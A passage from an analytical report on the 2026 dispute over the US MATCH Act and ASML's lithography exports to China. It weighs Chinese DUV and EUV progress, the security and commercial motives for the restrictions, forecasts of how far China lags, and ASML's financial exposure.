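In June 2026 the dispute turned to whether China already had an EUV machine, which all sides agreed it should not have. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that one might be operating there. ASML denied this, Gore-Langton reported, and says it has never shipped one to China.

The US government has published no evidence for the claim, and there are practical reasons to doubt it. ASML makes so few EUV machines that it ought to know where each one went, and a diverted machine would still need parts and expert maintenance. A diversion is still possible, because ASML's statement about what it shipped doesn't show what a customer or middleman might have done later. But the burden of proof lies with those making the accusation, and they have not met it in public.

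The claim was more damaging because the Dutch government was lobbying against the MATCH Act that same month, arguing that the Netherlands must decide its own export controls. An EUV machine in China would have undermined both the government's assurance that those controls worked and Fouquet's argument that China's lack of EUV keeps it well behind.

### The Dutch and European response

The Dutch government at first hoped for a compromise, and on 24 September the prime minister, Rob Jetten, was "confident" of reaching one, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026). His confidence made sense if the decision was President Trump's, but a deal with the White House would not by itself stop Congress from passing a law.

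IO+ estimated in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk. The company's sales in China were about €9.5 billion in 2025, so a loss of that size would be most of its business there.

By mid-November the Dutch government was speaking more firmly. In *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the government told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. Members of the Tweede Kamer backed the government, and some called for European measures to protect leading companies. The MP Nicole Maes called the bill "disastrous for ASML".

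The Netherlands then raised the matter at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported it, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Germany has its own industrial reasons, since two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Zeiss warned that the measures would burden European companies disproportionately and could disrupt chip supplies worldwide.

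Several ministers raised the bill with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said "controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed". He said there was "no leakage" from European controls and offered the United States closer coordination on an equal footing. This was more European support than ASML had received in earlier disputes, and it came close to what Fouquet had asked for in March 2025. But Šefčovič did not announce any countermeasure that might make Congress reconsider.

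On 2 December Jetten stood beside the French president, Emmanuel Macron, in Paris and called the bill "buitengewoon onverstandig", or extremely unwise. He said that Europe and the United States needed each other and that existing agreements were enough to address concerns about advanced technology, as reported in Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026). Dutch and French ministers were also preparing the first summit of the Tech Creators Coalition, an initiative by ASML and seven other European companies, including Airbus and Siemens, to attract investment and strengthen European industry. ASML was thus helping to build political support, the lack of which Wennink had criticised a few weeks earlier.

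Two days later Jetten announced that the cabinet would write to Congress, after a similar letter from the Tweede Kamer, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026). He also planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The defence bill

The MATCH Act was not law on 5 December 2026. Its supporters were trying to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets US defence policy. A measure attached to that bill can become law without a separate vote, because few members will reject the whole bill over one provision.

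Rodriguez (2026) reported in *House Passes Trump-Backed Military Bill* that the House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. By mid-October the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can go to the president. In late November the terms of the MATCH Act were still under negotiation.

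Dagblad010 reported that Congress was due to vote in mid-December, and that the MATCH Act was almost certain to pass as long as it remained tied to the defence bill. The unsigned guide had also predicted this route, but with negotiators weakening the measure. It described the 150-day deadline and the power to control allied machines as the provisions most likely to be removed. Without them, ASML would still face pressure from Washington, but the Dutch government would keep the final decision on its licences. If both provisions stayed unchanged and the bill became law at the end of December, the Netherlands would have until the end of May 2027 to match the American rules, or until late August with the waiver.

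## Does the evidence support what ASML's leaders say about restrictions?

Wennink and Fouquet have made three main claims against tighter restrictions: that they speed up Chinese rivals' progress, that the American motive is economic, and that China remains many years behind. The first claim is plausible but hard to prove. On the second, the evidence shows that Washington is inconsistent, but not that its security concerns are a pretext for commercial aims. Outside evidence supports the third claim for EUV, but less clearly for DUV, the technology the MATCH Act would cut off.

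### China's own machines

China has begun to make immersion DUV machines in small numbers, and it has an EUV prototype that is not known to have made a chip.

China's effort to build lithography machines produced little for most of the past two decades. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. It briefly sold one basic model in the early 2010s but has made no commercial sales of the more advanced model it prototyped in 2011, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026). Yuliangsheng, a newer company with ties to Huawei, had a machine on trial at SMIC by September 2025, intended for 28-nanometre-class chips.

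In July 2026 Reuters reported that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started mass-producing immersion DUV machines with teams drawn from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. The plan was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to the story as carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Reuters' source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* puts ASML's output at 130 a year.

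Reuters also revealed the EUV prototype, in December 2025. Former ASML engineers built it under false names, using parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). They finished it in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors* reports that it could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The Chinese government wants it to produce working chips by 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to TechSpot's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

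In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, unveiled a separate EUV light source with an output of 15 watts. It is three to five years from mass production, according to Li (2026) in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist quoted by Jo (2026) in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, suspects that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, write in *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* that Chinese companies and local governments also exaggerate their progress to win funding. Exaggeration is less of a worry with the Shenzhen prototype, because the state tried to keep it secret.

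### Do restrictions speed up Chinese rivals?

The best argument for ASML's claim is that a ban gives Chinese toolmakers the customers they lack. A new lithography machine improves when a chipmaker runs thousands of wafers through it and reports what goes wrong. Chinese chipmakers have had little reason to do this with a domestic machine while they could buy a better one from ASML. Low and colleagues quote a Chinese semiconductor executive who said in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared" to use a domestic machine in its factories.

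Something like this has already happened with other equipment. The memory-chip maker YMTC bought about half of its equipment from American suppliers before the United States restricted it in 2022. YMTC is now moving towards factories that use mostly Chinese tools, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

The dates also fit what ASML's leaders say. StratNews Global says the EUV prototype came from a six-year programme, which would have begun around 2019, when the Dutch let ASML's EUV licence lapse. Aishengna dates from August 2023, after the Dutch published their DUV rules but before the rules took effect.

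However, China wanted its own machines long before that. The US House Select Committee on the CCP points out in *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025) that in 2015 China's industrial planners set targets for domestic immersion DUV machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The committee argues that Chinese toolmakers may already have as much state money as they can absorb, so a ban could hardly make Beijing try harder. Production of immersion machines began about a year later than planned, and only in tiny numbers. Even if the restrictions have spurred China on, they haven't put it ahead of its own schedule, though that schedule may never have been realistic.

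Moolenaar, the committee's chair, went further, telling the newspaper Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would "inevitably use these machines to build its own industry" and eventually push ASML out of the market, as IO+ reported. The Shenzhen prototype partly supports his claim, since its builders used ASML parts. Low and colleagues also note that Chinese engineers can learn by dismantling the DUV machines they import. Nobody has measured whether Chinese toolmakers gain more from copying imported machines or from the customers they win when those machines are withheld.

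ASML's leaders have not been entirely consistent. In October 2026 its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development, according to Zhang's *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. That same week Fouquet said Chinese lithography companies had made no significant progress and lacked motivation, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). Both could be right if a DUV ban would give those companies the motivation they lack. But Fouquet's remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that seven years of restrictions have already created a serious rival.

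A burst of Chinese effort after a ban does not show that the ban caused it, because nobody can observe what China would have done without restrictions. Washington tightened the restrictions partly because China was advancing, and over the same years Beijing spent more on chips and demand for AI chips rose sharply. A fairer test would compare Chinese factories that can still buy ASML's immersion machines with those that cannot. If only the second group adopts Aishengna's machines in volume, ASML's claim will look much stronger. Low and colleagues also regard adoption by working factories as the best evidence of progress, well ahead of any announcement.

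Even if ASML is right, a ban might not be a mistake, because it would deprive China of machines in the meantime. The House committee found that Chinese customers bought 70% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024. Half that share of 130 machines would be about 45 a year, more than twice what Aishengna plans to make in 2027. A government might accept a Chinese competitor in, say, 2032 instead of 2035 in return for several years in which China is short of machines. The committee similarly credits the existing controls with "some success" because China's capacity for advanced logic chips has grown little since the United States restricted SMIC in 2020, while its share of older chips has risen.

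### Security or economics?

The security case for restricting DUV depends largely on Huawei's Ascend chips, which China uses for AI. SMIC makes advanced chips for Huawei on DUV machines by multiple patterning. In one version, engineers coat the sides of each printed line with a thin film and then remove the line, which leaves two narrower lines. Doing this twice gives four. In late 2023, SiCarrier, Yuliangsheng's parent company, patented a way to make 5-nanometre-class chips with this method, according to TrendForce (2025).

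TrendForce repeated estimates that SMIC's 5-nanometre wafers could cost up to 50% more than those of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker, with as few as 33% of SMIC's chips working. These second-hand figures concern a harder process than the 7-nanometre one SMIC was using for Huawei by 2023. For 7-nanometre chips made on the older NXT:1980i, the House committee says only that efficiency and yield appear to be much lower than normal.

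A state that wants AI chips for its armed forces may be willing to pay that price, but so far it has not bought very many. The US government assessed that Huawei would make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025. One outside analysis put the figure at 800,000, thanks to a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts. The committee expected American companies to produce and deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States that year, many of them at least twice as powerful. Huawei's output would therefore be between about 1% and 6% of the American total by number, and less by computing power. This suggests that the existing controls have already achieved a good deal. It also raises a doubt about the next step, because if memory is the bottleneck, fewer lithography machines at SMIC would make less difference. (China's CXMT, which plans to make such memory,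 also depends on foreign equipment.)

The committee's evidence about customers is more awkward for ASML. It obtained sales data from five toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and the American companies Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research. Five Chinese chipmakers on US restricted lists, including SMIC and YMTC, were among each toolmaker's top 30 Chinese customers. In 2024 ASML sold $2.98 billion of equipment to companies then on one of those lists, compared with $786 million for the three American toolmakers combined. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, after the Netherlands restricted newer models.

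The committee did not allege that ASML broke any law, and most of these sales needed no American licence. Some of the growth in sales to restricted companies may have come from the lists getting longer. Sales to YMTC, for example, counted only after the US government had listed it. Still, the figures show that American officials had a concrete reason to worry about who was using ASML's machines.

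ASML's side of the argument rests on what Washington allows American companies to do, above all its decision to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. An H200 provides AI computing power immediately, without SMIC having to make chips by the difficult process of multiple patterning. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* notes that the policy reversal also covered AMD's chips. The committee's own findings show that the US Commerce Department was lenient. Between 2021 and 2024 it approved 110 of one toolmaker's 196 applications to supply SMIC or its affiliates and refused only 22, although the approvals were probably for less advanced equipment.

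Beijing seems to agree that buying foreign chips keeps China dependent on the seller, since it has ordered new state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. That dependence explains why Washington might treat machines more strictly than chips, but it doesn't explain why Washington should take a share of the revenue.

Fouquet's charge also has a problem when applied to lithography. The committee concedes that no American company makes machines that compete with ASML's main products. An immersion ban would bring Applied Materials and Lam no new sales and might reduce their existing ones, because a factory that cannot print patterns needs less etching equipment. American chip companies might gain if Huawei made fewer Ascend chips, but Beijing's order limits how much of that market they could win. The commercial motive is easier to see in rules that extend to ASML and Tokyo Electron the restrictions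 American companies already face. The committee calls a more level playing field an "added benefit" of such rules, and its evidence about Chinese customers gives no reason to think that security is a pretext for a trade aim.

### How far behind is China?

In July 2024 Fouquet estimated that China was a decade behind the United States in chip technology (Lim, 2024). By one simple measure, his estimate was close. TSMC started 7-nanometre production in 2018 and now makes 2-nanometre chips, while Low and colleagues still put China's most advanced production at 7 nanometres in 2026.

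The more important question is when China will have machines that let it catch up. These are the main forecasts from 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis | March | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues | June | Large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s | Large-scale production in the late 2030s |
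| The bank UBS | September | High-volume production of machines in two to five years | Unlikely within ten years |
| Experts interviewed by Jo | October | No estimate | No viable machine expected within ten years |

The forecasts for EUV conflict less than they seem. ASML had what were arguably pre-commercial machines from 2006, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. China could therefore meet its target of working chips in 2028 or 2030 and still be years from making them in quantity. Low and colleagues get their late-2030s date by adding 12 to 14 years, based on ASML's experience, to the completion of the Shenzhen prototype in 2025.

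The agreement among these four forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because forecasters keep reasoning from ASML's history, as the only company to have commercialised EUV. UBS also did this when it compared China's present abilities with ASML's in about 2004. China might go faster than ASML did because it knows which approaches failed. For example, ASML tried xenon as the fuel for its light source before it settled on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also hire former ASML staff and steal designs. On the other hand, China has no equivalent of Zeiss for optics, and its chipmakers have less experience of perfecting new machines. Fouquet's decade is a reasonable estimate for EUV, but China could take less time.

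Forecasts for DUV vary much more. UBS's estimate would put Chinese immersion machines in high-volume production between 2028 and 2031. Low and colleagues were forecasting a harder milestone, large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips with Chinese machines, which explains part of the difference. They also published a month before the news about Aishengna. If UBS is right, ASML could lose many of its Chinese DUV customers within a few years even without the MATCH Act. That would weaken the commercial case for keeping them, but it would also shorten the period in which a ban could hurt China.

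### What ASML stands to lose

ASML's leaders have an obvious interest in export restrictions because the company does business in China. The table shows China's share of ASML's sales. Some figures are shares of total sales, which include servicing and upgrades, and others are shares of machine sales alone.

| Period | China's share | Share of |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 25% | Total sales |
| 2024 | 36% | Total sales |
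| 2025 | 29.1% | Total sales |
| First quarter of 2026 | 19% | Machine sales |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 14% | Machine sales |
| All of 2026 (ASML's forecast) | About 20% | Total sales |

After falling in early 2026, ASML's revenue from mainland China rose by 109.5% between the second and third quarters, according to *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 中财网. Chinese customers may have been buying ahead of the MATCH Act, as they seem to have done before the Dutch rules of 2023, but one quarter of data is too little to tell. Fouquet attributed the demand to new chip factories and expected it to continue in 2027 and beyond.

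The bill could cost ASML the equivalent of roughly 2% to 18% of its expected 2026 sales, depending on the estimate used. ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion that year (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). The midpoint is about $51 billion at an assumed $1.15 to the euro. IO+ gives a usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for lost servicing, which would equal 2% to 3% of sales. The highest estimate, $9 billion for lost sales and servicing together, would equal about 18%.

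The net loss would probably be much smaller, at least at first, because ASML cannot make enough machines for its other customers. It had planned to raise its capacity for immersion DUV and standard EUV machines by about 30% in 2027, and now thinks that will not be enough. Customers expect the shortage to last until at least 2028, according to 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026), another Chinese financial report. When Wennink was chief executive, he said that if China could not expand, "the fabs would be built somewhere else", and ASML's prospects for 2030 would not change much. The House committee quotes him to argue that ASML doesn't need the Chinese market.

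Some of what ASML sells in China would be harder to sell elsewhere. Chinese customers bought 64% of its simpler, non-immersion machines in 2024, and the AI boom increases demand for those machines less. Servicing income from China would disappear, because it comes from machines already in Chinese factories. Losing its Chinese customers would also hurt ASML far more if the AI boom ended.

Competition from China may worry ASML more than losing a year or two of sales. Its market value fell by about $44 billion when news of the Chinese immersion machines broke in July 2026, although JP Morgan analysts saw no threat from a handful of machines. Fouquet could therefore sincerely believe his warnings about Chinese rivals while also having money at stake. His financial interest is a reason to check what he says, and forecasters who don't sell the machines largely agree with him about EUV.

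The $9 billion estimate also leaves out Chinese retaliation. According to IO+, under decrees China adopted in 2026, a foreign company could face severe punishment if it abandoned a Chinese contract because another country's sanctions required it to. If the MATCH Act passed, ASML might be unable to obey American law without breaking Chinese law.
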